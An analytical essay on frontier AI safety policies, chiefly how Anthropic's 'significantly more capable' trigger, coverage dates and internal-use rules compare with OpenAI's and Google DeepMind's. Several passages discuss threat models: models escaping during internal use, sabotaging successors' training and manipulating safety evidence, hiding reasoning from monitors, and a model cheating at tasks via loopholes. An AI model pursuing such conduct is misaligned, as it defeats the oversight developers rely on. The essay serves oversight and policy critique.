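In its August report, Anthropic described an unreleased model, Model 2, as somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model. Mowshowitz noted that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress, though he suspected that this understated the difference. On a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. If Anthropic released a model with these scores, it could reasonably argue either that the model was "significantly more capable" than Mythos 5 or that it wasn't.

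The policy also focuses on only three kinds of risk: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's intentions or accepted ethical standards. Mowshowitz found it odd that the policy leaves out cyberattacks. A model that was much better at hacking might well count as "significantly more capable", but Anthropic could publish the required analysis without discussing hacking.

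### How the comparison changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, compares a new public model with a different set of earlier models.

| | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison models | Those in the most recent Risk Report | All those whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, in a Risk Report, a system card or elsewhere |
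| What Anthropic publishes between reports | How the new model changes the analysis in the Risk Report | An analysis of the new model's risks, such as how it changes earlier analyses |
| Public models in a Risk Report | All those available on the day of publication | All those available on a "coverage date" up to 30 days earlier |

Anthropic almost certainly changed the comparison models in version 3.3, on May 26. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) still has the February wording, and the change log for version 3.2 mentions only new powers and briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. For version 3.3, Anthropic wrote that it had refined its approach to "off-cycle updates", its term for analyses of individual models between reports. None of the five changes it listed for version 3.4 concerns the comparison.

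Anthropic didn't explain why it changed the wording, but events that spring suggest it wanted to avoid repetitive discussions of similarly capable models. On April 7, six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, it published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an analysis of its new model Claude Mythos Preview. The February Risk Report didn't cover that model, so under the old wording, any later release about as capable would have needed its own discussion until the next Risk Report came out, even if it added nothing new.

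### A chain of small steps

Under the new wording, the baseline for comparison can also change with every release. Suppose "significantly" means five points on a capability index, and the best model in the latest Risk Report scores 150. Suppose also that Anthropic releases a model every month, each three points better than the last, and analyses the relevant risks in each system card.

| Release | Score | Gain under version 3.0 | Gain under version 3.4 |
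|---|---|---|---|
| First | 153 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 156 | 6, so an analysis is due | 3 |
| Third | 159 | 9, so an analysis is due | 3 |
| Fourth | 162 | 12, so an analysis is due | 3 |

Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to explain how the second, third and fourth models affect the latest Risk Report. Under version 3.4, none of the four models counts as significantly more capable, although the fourth is 12 points better than any model in that report.

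This is less serious than it looks, because the baseline for comparison moves only when Anthropic publishes an analysis. If Anthropic released the first model without one, the baseline would stay at 150 and the second model would trigger the rule. Under the rule, Anthropic must therefore analyse any publicly released model that is significantly more capable than every model it has already analysed.

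The quality of the analysis can decline. Anthropic wrote in the change log for version 3.4 that it aims to hold Risk Reports to a higher standard of thoroughness than system cards, yet a system card is enough to change which model the next one is compared with. The policy sets no minimum depth for the analysis. In each card, Anthropic could argue that the model barely differs from its predecessor, and it wouldn't have to check whether the reasoning in the last Risk Report still held after four such models.

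The word "or" creates another gap. New models can be compared with an earlier model once Anthropic has publicly analysed the earlier model's risks related to biological and chemical weapons, misalignment "or" automated research. Under a literal reading, a system card that covers only weapons would be enough, and Anthropic could then compare that model with a new one that has a much greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic may not have intended this, and replacing "or" with "and" would prevent it.

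Unreleased models can also raise the threshold. Anthropic analysed Model 2 in the August report, so to meet the threshold a new public model now has to be significantly more capable than Model 2, not just more capable than the best model customers already have. Version 3.0 would have had the same effect, since it also counted every model in the latest Risk Report. An analysis of a model that only staff use may be of little help in judging what the public could do with a similar one.

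Anthropic had earlier promised a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly better than Claude Opus 4.5. That promise avoided these problems because the comparison model stayed the same, so small gains from one model to the next added up. The disadvantage is that every new frontier model will eventually be clearly better than Opus 4.5 and require a report.

A compromise would be to accept a system card as the analysis for that release but keep comparing later models with the latest Risk Report. Anthropic would then have to revisit its fuller argument once small capability gains had added up to a large one.

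### What the periodic reports cover

The Risk Report limits how long such a chain can continue, because Anthropic has to include every public model available on the coverage date, however little each one improved on the last. In the example, the fourth model would appear in the next report even though it never triggered a separate analysis.

But Anthropic can include a model in a report without saying much about it. Anthropic said its first *Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed the company's activities as a whole and considered all its models, including those it ran only internally. Most of the analysis, however, concerned Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. For known chemical and biological weapons, the report also examined Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable model that had only Anthropic's lighter safeguards.

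An appendix sorted the models into categories. Anthropic presumed that most of the models it or its customers had fine-tuned were about as capable as the models they came from, and it had not evaluated their alignment. It hadn't evaluated the alignment of its small, narrow-purpose models either, such as those that detect misuse. Anthropic reasoned that many of these models posed a low risk whatever their alignment, because they had such limited abilities or were used so little.

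That is convincing for a small model that only sorts messages, but less so for fine-tuned models, which can far outperform the originals at a single task. The policy lets Anthropic analyse similar models as a group if it justifies doing so, but the analysis is reliable only to the extent that the models are in fact similar.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how quickly the report became outdated. METR noted that its claims applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not to Mythos Preview. METR also concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic framed the questions. A drawback of letting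 a company choose its evidence is that it can use a survey instead of running a new test.

The August *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2 and covers other models more briefly. Anthropic listed as one of the report's limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If that happened, even a small step up from an analysed model could make the old analysis wrong.

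In that report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The rule for analyses between reports might not cover such a change, because it applies only when a new model is more capable or riskier. Anthropic could wait until the next Risk Report to address an incident that changed its view of its existing models. Meta, by contrast, promises to update a published report after a major incident.

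### The 30-day coverage date

Under version 3.0, a Risk Report had to cover every model that was public when the report came out. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has been able to choose a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. It can leave out models released after that date, as well as recent changes to its safeguards and other activities. It may add newer information but doesn't guarantee that it will be complete.

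Anthropic explained that it wanted the reports to be thorough and to stay useful for several months, which is difficult if staff have to add last-minute changes. This is reasonable for a document of nearly 200 pages, because without a cut-off, a release in the final week could force staff to rewrite much of their argument or tempt them to add a hasty paragraph.

The August report has a coverage date of July 15. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that the report therefore didn't have to cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released later. Mowshowitz remarked that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now felt like "quite a while".

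The coverage date also lengthens the longest possible wait. Under version 3.0, a model released the day after a Risk Report would appear in the next one within six months. Under version 3.4, the wait can be about seven months:

1. Anthropic sets a coverage date and releases a new model the next day.
2. It publishes the Risk Report 30 days after the coverage date, without the new model.
3. It publishes the next report six months later, and this one includes the model.

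At the growth rate Anthropic assumed for pretrained models in 2024, effective compute rises about 3.4-fold in six months and 4.2-fold in seven, so the extra month takes the gap past the fourfold limit in the first two policies. Anthropic has to publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If a model falls just short of that standard, a system card might be the only published analysis of it for the full seven months.

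### METR's reviews of the August report

Two outside reviews of the August report examined whether its conclusions were sound. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), conducted for METR in October, assessed Anthropic's case on misalignment. The reviewers relied only on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, none of which affected their conclusions.

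Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they thought it was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

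How long Anthropic's conclusion lasts depends on why the risk is low. If good safeguards keep it low, the conclusion might hold for several generations of models. But if it is low mainly because the models can't yet do enough harm, the conclusion becomes less reliable with every improvement, and "significantly more capable" has to mean capable enough that the conclusion no longer holds.

Overall capability may also be the wrong thing to measure. Anthropic's argument in its Risk Report starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as reasoning through a complicated plan without writing it down. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. If a new model improved a great deal at hiding its reasoning but only slightly at everything else, Anthropic might decide that it wasn't significantly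 more capable, even though it undermined that claim. Google DeepMind's current rule handles this better in one respect, because it depends on whether a change could undermine the company's reasons for accepting a model's risks.

METR published its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on November 5, after Anthropic had given it extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15, the coverage date, had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic could have received a private review sooner, but the public learned of the disagreement 16 weeks after the coverage date. By then, the next Risk Report could come within days, though it was not yet due.

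Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the company has removed important information from the public report. In August, Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust hadn't asked for a review, and that he would have if he were in its position.

On July 8, a week before the coverage date, Anthropic also made the research threshold harder to cross. Under version 3.1, one way to cross it was for AI progress to reach twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Under version 3.4, progress also has to be twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without such help. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. If AI tools merely made up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress wouldn't necessarily accelerate.

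Mowshowitz thought the new wording was harder to understand but acceptable. He objected to the general practice of relaxing rules as models approach them. He expected developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed one. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly made good release decisions so far, but wanted them to honour their thresholds even when doing so seemed unnecessary, because companies in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why a rule shouldn't apply.

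## How developers applied their triggers to named releases, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's triggers have always compared a new model with earlier ones, so the company usually reports that comparison for each release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to evaluate a new frontier model before its first public release, even if it is only slightly better than the last, so they have less to decide until they update the model.

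In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests late, but it didn't name the model. It has since made statements about particular releases.

### Claude Opus 4.1: below the trigger but tested anyway

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, when version 2.2 of its policy was in force. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the model met neither condition for being "notably more capable" than Claude Opus 4, so the policy didn't require new tests.

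Outsiders can check one of the two conditions. Six months of fine-tuning and elicitation couldn't have accumulated, because Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May. Anthropic gave no figure for the other condition, a fourfold rise in effective compute, when it stated its conclusion. But the conclusion is plausible, because effective compute would rise only about 1.9-fold in three months at the 11.8-fold annual growth that Anthropic had assumed for pretrained models.

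Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, covering weapons, autonomy and cyberattacks, to track the model's progress and check safety assumptions. An AI auditor also held 1,160 simulated conversations with the model, many in extreme situations. Opus 4.1 cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4, but on some tests it was slightly more likely to cheat at a task by exploiting a loophole. Effective compute wouldn't have captured either change, because both concern how the model behaves rather than what it can do.

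Mowshowitz accepted the decision in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*. He wrote that some threshold is necessary, since nobody wants a tiny revision to require a full round of testing, and that he was glad Anthropic had done the extra tests.

### The pledge made with Opus 4.5

Anthropic promised to write a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly better than Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model this promise covered, and Anthropic published its report on February 10, 2026.

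The policy itself didn't require this report. It required a written case about the risks of misaligned goals only if a model crossed the lower threshold for AI research, and Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 hadn't. The pledge instead depended on whether the model was clearly better than a named model, which is easier to judge than whether it had crossed the threshold.

Two weeks later, Anthropic adopted its third policy. In its first Risk Report, also from February, Anthropic reassessed the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and called it "very low but not negligible". In later system cards, Anthropic cited the new policy's rule about "significantly more capable" models, rather than the pledge, as the reason it might have to publish a risk analysis.

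### Mythos Preview: "significantly more capable"

Claude Mythos Preview, released on April 7, 2026, under version 3.1, is the model that most clearly met the new standard. In its risk update, Anthropic used the policy's own phrase, calling the model "significantly more capable" than any earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores.

The size of the improvement also weakened some of Anthropic's evidence for safety. One argument was that people had used earlier Claude models very widely without finding signs of dangerous hidden goals, so a similar new model probably didn't have them either. Anthropic gave this argument less weight because the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between previous releases. Anthropic had also deliberately tried to create misaligned models to see how easily training could go wrong, but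 it was less confident that the findings applied to Mythos Preview because it had used much weaker Claude Sonnet 4 models.

This suggests defining a model as "significantly" more capable if the evidence from its predecessors no longer applies to it. Anthropic hasn't adopted that definition, but it would be more useful than a general impression of how much better a model is.

Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected customers, so it did not assess risks from use by the general public. Those risks became relevant with Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were available to everyone. Anthropic therefore also assessed whether a model might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. A rule based only on capability wouldn't have required this, since neither model was as capable as Mythos Preview. OpenAI's framework handles this better, at least on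 paper, because a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model can itself be a trigger.

### Clearing a model by comparison with a stronger one

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May 2026, under version 3.3 of its safety framework. It judged the model weaker than Mythos Preview, which it had already analysed, so Opus 4.8 couldn't be "significantly more capable" than every model analysed before it.

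Anthropic also used this comparison to decide which tests to run. For chemical and biological weapons, it ran only automated evaluations and skipped red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with the model's help. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold for novel weapons because of its poor strategic judgement and weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, and it reasoned that a weaker model would be too.

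That follows only if Opus 4.8 is weaker than Mythos Preview in every way that matters. Anthropic published 21 pairs of biology scores for the two models, and Opus 4.8 scored lower in 16, the same in three and higher in two. It was slightly better at predicting how RNA sequences would behave, scoring 0.786 against 0.768. Its other lead was large, at 0.457 against 0.088, on one of the five criteria in a test of designing DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene synthesis companies.

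A model with lower scores on most tests can still be better at a particular dangerous task, because failing at one step can make the whole task fail. If the five criteria were independent steps that all had to succeed, multiplying the scores would give Opus 4.8 an 11% chance of success and Mythos Preview 7%, even though Mythos Preview scored as high or higher on four of them. The criteria probably aren't independent steps, so this doesn't mean that Opus 4.8 is more dangerous.

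Anthropic has a good reply here, because the DNA test concerns known weapons, and the company already treated Opus 4.8 as possibly dangerous in that area and applied its stronger safeguards. For novel weapons, it claimed only that Opus 4.8 was no better on the most relevant evaluations. The argument is less convincing for chemical weapons, because Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming on them and relied on automated biology tests, one organic chemistry test and its findings about Mythos Preview.

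Anthropic had also changed the threshold for novel weapons between the two releases. In version 3.1, a model crossed it if it significantly helped people make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In version 3.3, a model must be able to replace scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic called this a clarification and said its earlier arguments would still apply. Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and that "revision", the word Anthropic used when it updated the policy, is more accurate.

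"Revision" is the better word, but the new threshold is easier to meet in one respect, because it covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, whereas the old one covered only far more destructive ones. A model could therefore cross the new threshold without crossing the old one. The weaknesses Anthropic found in Mythos Preview suggest it falls short of both, so the conclusion about Opus 4.8 probably holds.

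Anthropic used similar comparisons for four other releases. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, states that the model didn't advance the company's capability frontier. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, states that the model was "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5.

A description of a model's "overall" capability can leave out how capable it is in a particular area. In a later summary on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) described Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as its previous frontier in automated AI research, one of the risks its policy covers. Opus 5 was therefore among Anthropic's most capable models in at least one risk area.

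Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, scored 167.93 on Anthropic's capability index, only 1.19 points below Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic judged it "well below" Opus 5.5 at developing new chemical or biological weapons, and released it with less extensive safeguards. A trigger based on the index alone would treat the two models as almost equal.

Anthropic ran only automated weapons tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, because it wasn't at the frontier. Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of an RNA test, but it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. Opus 4.8 had also narrowly beaten a stronger model at predicting RNA properties, so this score may be a poor guide to a model's broader ability in biology.

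Anthropic skipped weapons tests with human experts for both Opus 4.8 and Haiku 5.5 because neither model advanced the frontier. This approach resembles the two-stage testing in its 2024 policy, except that the third policy doesn't require the second stage.

### Models that moved the frontier

In June 2026, under version 3.3 of its safety framework, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. They are the same model, but Fable 5 has stricter safeguards and is available to the public. Anthropic said the model advanced its frontier, so it couldn't rely on evaluation results from a stronger earlier model.

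It therefore carried out much more extensive tests:

- Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and someone skilled at using language models, worked on a catastrophic biological scenario.
- Seven chemists worked on a novel chemical agent with the model's help, and three others used only the internet.
- Six biologists, paired with language model experts, had 16 hours to develop strategies for biological resistance. Independent experts judged whether the results matched those of world-leading specialists.
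- Other experts probed the model for dangerous help, METR tested it independently, and Anthropic ran its usual automated evaluations.

Anthropic quoted the rule about "significantly more capable" models in the system card, but didn't say in its summary of findings whether Mythos 5 met that standard. The company wrote that the model "modestly" exceeded Mythos Preview on tests related to autonomy, which suggests that it didn't. But Anthropic also wrote that the risk from novel weapons was higher than for any earlier model, and that the model was much less clearly below the threshold than before, which suggests that it did.

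The answer had little practical effect because Anthropic updated its risk analysis in the card anyway. But Anthropic says it may publish such analyses voluntarily, so readers can't infer from one that a model met the trigger.

Anthropic described the improvement from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 as modest, but most people couldn't use Mythos Preview. The best model available to everyone had been Opus 4.8, so the public received a larger improvement than that with Fable 5.

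Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, under version 3.4. It described them as comparable to or slightly stronger than its previous best models at automated AI research, with modest gains on automated tests for novel weapons. It also found "somewhat stronger covert capabilities" than in earlier models. This increase matters somewhat more than its size suggests, because the argument in the August Risk Report depends on those capabilities being weak. Anthropic concluded that the risk from misalignment was still low.

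The two models also had the strongest cyber capabilities of any Anthropic had released, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to analyse the risk of cyberattacks.

Opus 5.5 followed the same month. Anthropic rated it equal to or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in automated AI research. The model scored 55.8% on an internal test based on engineering problems Anthropic's staff had solved, well below the 85% the company would expect from a model able to replace its researchers. In the same summary, Anthropic told customers that early testers had seen "large jumps" on their most complex work. Both descriptions may be accurate, since many customers would have been comparing it with Opus 5 rather than Mythos 5.1.

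Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that during testing the model solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls it "moderately more capable" than its predecessor.

Mowshowitz also quoted a result from Anthropic's biology tests. Graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, 79% more than the 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz considered the results a modest improvement and agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold for novel weapons. But he wanted Anthropic to say what score would have put the model above the threshold, and he doubted that the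 company's methods would give advance warning of a sudden change.

Anthropic released four frontier models in about five months, and Anthropic or Mowshowitz described each as only modestly or moderately better than its predecessor in at least one important area. The current comparison rule can miss such gradual progress. The August Risk Report covers Mythos 5 but none of the three later releases. Anthropic has until mid-February 2027 to include those in a Risk Report.

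However, the report also covers the stronger, unreleased Model 2. If all three models took the same test of research ability, Opus 5.5's score of 55.8% falls between those of Mythos 5 and Model 2, within the range Anthropic had already analysed.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.2 and automated research

Mowshowitz described Anthropic's process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes", though he thought this usually led to good decisions. He objected mainly to Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold for automated research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

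One way to cross Anthropic's threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress. Anthropic clarified in April that this means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, so METR's figure may not measure the same thing. If the two measures are close, though, METR's estimate of 1.9, which might be as high as 3, can't rule out a doubling. Under its second policy, Anthropic would have had to treat the model as past the threshold unless it could make a convincing case otherwise, so Mowshowitz's objection would have been much harder to dismiss.

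### OpenAI's o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, under version 2 of its framework. As new frontier models, they required testing regardless of how much they had improved. OpenAI reported in the system card that its Safety Advisory Group had found both models below the High threshold in all three categories.

Outside organisations also tested the models. METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints and estimated that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability, which was better than it had projected from previous trends. Pattern Labs, a security company, tested o3 on 36 hacking challenges. The model solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

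METR's result shows the advantage of testing every major release. Progress was faster than METR had expected. OpenAI's rule applied whether or not OpenAI had predicted this, while a rule that depended on a forecast might have missed it.

OpenAI's website dates this system card March 1, 2024, more than a year before the framework it cites. This is obviously an error, but a less obvious one could make a late test appear on time to outsiders checking whether a company followed its rules.

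Google DeepMind avoided repeating expensive weapons tests for Gemini 3 Pro by relying on tests of an earlier version. Anthropic also avoided repeating expensive work on Opus 4.8 by comparing two models, but Google DeepMind compared two versions of the same model, which are more likely than two different models to have the same strengths and weaknesses.

### The releases compared

| Release | Framework version | Comparison | Dangerous-capability tests |
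|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Not needed for a frontier release | By OpenAI and outside groups |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Not "notably more capable" than Opus 4 | Automated, voluntary |
| Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | No material change from an earlier version | Full weapons tests on the earlier version, a few on the final one |
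| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Anthropic 2.2 | Covered by the Opus 4.5 pledge | Evaluations before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | "Significantly more capable" than any earlier model | Automated and expert |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Weaker than Mythos Preview | Automated only, for weapons |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | "Modestly" ahead of Mythos Preview on autonomy | Automated, expert and outside |
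| Claude Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Doesn't advance the frontier | Evaluations before release |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | "Not more capable overall" than Fable 5 | Evaluations before release |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Comparable or slightly stronger in AI research | Automated, expert and outside |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | At or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in AI research | Automated, expert and outside |
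| Claude Sonnet 5.5, September 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Weaker than Opus 5.5 on most tests | Included automated weapons tests |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, October 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Weaker than the most advanced models | Automated only, for weapons |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | "Moderately more capable", according to Mowshowitz | Included trials with experts |

For only two of the twelve Anthropic releases in the table did Anthropic use the policy's own words to say whether the model met the trigger. Opus 4.1 did not, and Mythos Preview did. Opus 4.6 fell under the separate pledge. Five others almost certainly did not meet the trigger, because Anthropic had already analysed a model that it considered at least as capable overall. The remaining four advanced the frontier after Mythos Preview, so the word "significantly" matters most for them, but the table's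 descriptions don't settle whether any of them was "significantly more capable".

In these comparisons, Anthropic stated its conclusion alongside overall scores for both models only for Sonnet 5.5, and it didn't say how many points of difference would have been significant. It published no measurement for Opus 4.1 under the fourfold rule, even though that rule set a numerical threshold.

Anthropic's testing has been better than its explanations. It tested all six models that fell short of its trigger, including Opus 4.1, which its policy explicitly exempted from further testing.

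## Models in training and models used only inside the company

A developer may have a model for months before releasing it. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic called the dangers of merely possessing a powerful model "containment risks". Its examples include a model escaping during internal use and an attacker stealing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction.

A thief can copy a model's weights before its release, and the copy lacks the filters and monitoring of a public product. Staff may also give an unreleased model, and agents built on it, access to source code and to the computers that train other models. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that developers of very capable models account for internal tools that are less restricted than their products.

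A model can also help build its successor. Anthropic thinks the near-term risk of sabotage by misaligned models is most relevant inside major AI companies that use AI extensively. A model used there could influence how the company trains the next model and manipulate the evidence about the next model's safety. It could do this before being tested at release.

Some models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, may never be released, so a test tied to release would never be run on them. By contrast, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens assess the risks and restrict access before the work begins, rather than waiting until they have a product.

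### Why half-trained models are hard to test

Anthropic's first policy could require a test in the middle of a training run. Anthropic gave two reasons why the results might be hard to interpret.

The first is the lack of fine-tuning. A model partway through pretraining can continue a text but hasn't yet learned to follow instructions or use tools, so it may fail a task even if it has the knowledge the task requires.

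The second is that performance may not rise evenly with compute during training. Developers usually finish a run by making smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights, and loss often falls quickly in this phase. A checkpoint from before this phase can therefore look much weaker than the model the developer could soon make from it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a checkpoint's measured effective compute is four times that of the last finished model, so a test is due, and its loss is 3% higher than it would be after the final phase. If α, the exponent that links loss to compute, is 0.05, the measurement is too low by a factor of about 1.8 (1.03²⁰). The finished model would then have about 7.2 times the effective compute of the last one, which exceeds the sixfold safety buffer Anthropic was aiming for.

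Anthropic promised to fine-tune and evaluate models during training, and relied on the buffer to cover some of the remaining error. It expected to improve the method, for instance by adjusting task difficulty to allow for a partly trained model's limitations. At higher safety levels, it thought it might do the full fine-tuning even for mid-training tests. It also planned to forecast each model's capabilities before training began, but didn't treat the forecasts as commitments.

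Anthropic later dropped that promise. Its second policy relied on "routine" checks of new and existing models, and version 3.4 sets no schedule or condition for testing a model during training. The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant development decisions based on the company's risk assessments, and Anthropic briefs the Long-Term Benefit Trust on training, but neither step requires a test at any particular point.

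If OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI will select "an appropriate checkpoint" for its Preparedness Framework to cover. This lets OpenAI test the model when the results are likely to be informative, rather than at a point set by the amount of compute used. It also avoids weeks of testing on a model that has no realistic chance of being dangerous.

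But the clause doesn't help if the forecast is wrong, and the same is true of OpenAI's rule on unexpected gains. OpenAI also refers to one checkpoint, so if it chooses an early one, most of the gains from reinforcement learning could come afterwards. Testing at fixed intervals, with extra tests based on forecasts, would address both problems.

Google DeepMind says, more loosely, that it manages risk "as appropriate" for various checkpoints throughout development and measures changes in capability when a post-training run ends. Microsoft and Amazon also promise some evaluation during training.

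Reinforcement learning has made tests during training easier in one way, because the model can usually follow instructions by that stage. It has also made them more urgent, because a model that learns by running code and using tools can do harm while it is still training. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation for this stage. It describes full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability and make the same rigor hard to achieve.

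### The rules on internal use

The current frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all cover some internal use of models, but their requirements differ. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's first frameworks did not cover internal use.

| Developer and version | Internal models covered | What the developer must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Agents that substantially advance the capability frontier | Run automated tests and write a Capabilities Report | Before deployment |
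| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Models that have reached its stealth level or a critical level for AI research | Assess the remaining risk and approve it | Before "high-risk" internal deployment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already analysed | Publish an analysis | Within 30 days of determining this |

OpenAI has the best rule on timing because it must test a covered agent before deploying it, even if only OpenAI staff will use it. It's not entirely clear whether the rule covers a powerful model that isn't part of an agentic system, but this gap is small in practice because developers can turn almost any frontier model into an agent.

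The safeguards that follow are less consistent. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI requires protections against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that reaches the High level in cybersecurity. It has no such requirement for a model that reaches the High level in AI self-improvement, which means the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The framework's table of safeguards lists only stronger security for such a model, although it would have many opportunities to influence its successors.

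Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new framework was much better than the old one for covering misalignment during internal use, but pointed out that only cyber capabilities trigger the safeguards. OpenAI mentions a safeguards report on misalignment for models that are High in any category, but lists it as a "potential response" to models that can act alone for long periods.

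**Google DeepMind** separates misuse from misalignment. If a model reaches a critical level for weapons or hacking, it must reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before external deployment, but not before internal deployment or further development. The company considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent misuse by its own staff. It must still be satisfied with the security of the model's weights.

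For misalignment and AI research, Google DeepMind also has to approve high-risk internal deployments, but only once a model has reached the relevant level. The full assessment that would establish this is due only before the first external deployment. The company may find out earlier from its checks on checkpoints, but it hasn't promised to do a full assessment before its staff start using the model.

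Google DeepMind couldn't test in advance for its lower critical level for AI research, which a model reaches when it "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster as a result. That can happen only after internal use has begun, and the company says it may judge this partly by its own rate of progress. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement also includes a measure of this kind, which is met when a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace is sustained for several months. But OpenAI adds a leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, which evaluators could look for before anyone relied on the model.

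**Anthropic** has a deadline for publishing its analysis of an internal model, but not for testing the model. It must publish within 30 days of determining that the model's risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed, regardless of when staff first used it. If staff start using a model on January 1 and Anthropic makes that determination on March 1, the analysis is due by March 31, almost three months after the first use. If Anthropic doesn't reach the same conclusion until June, the deadline moves to July, so a company that delays investigating gets a later deadline.

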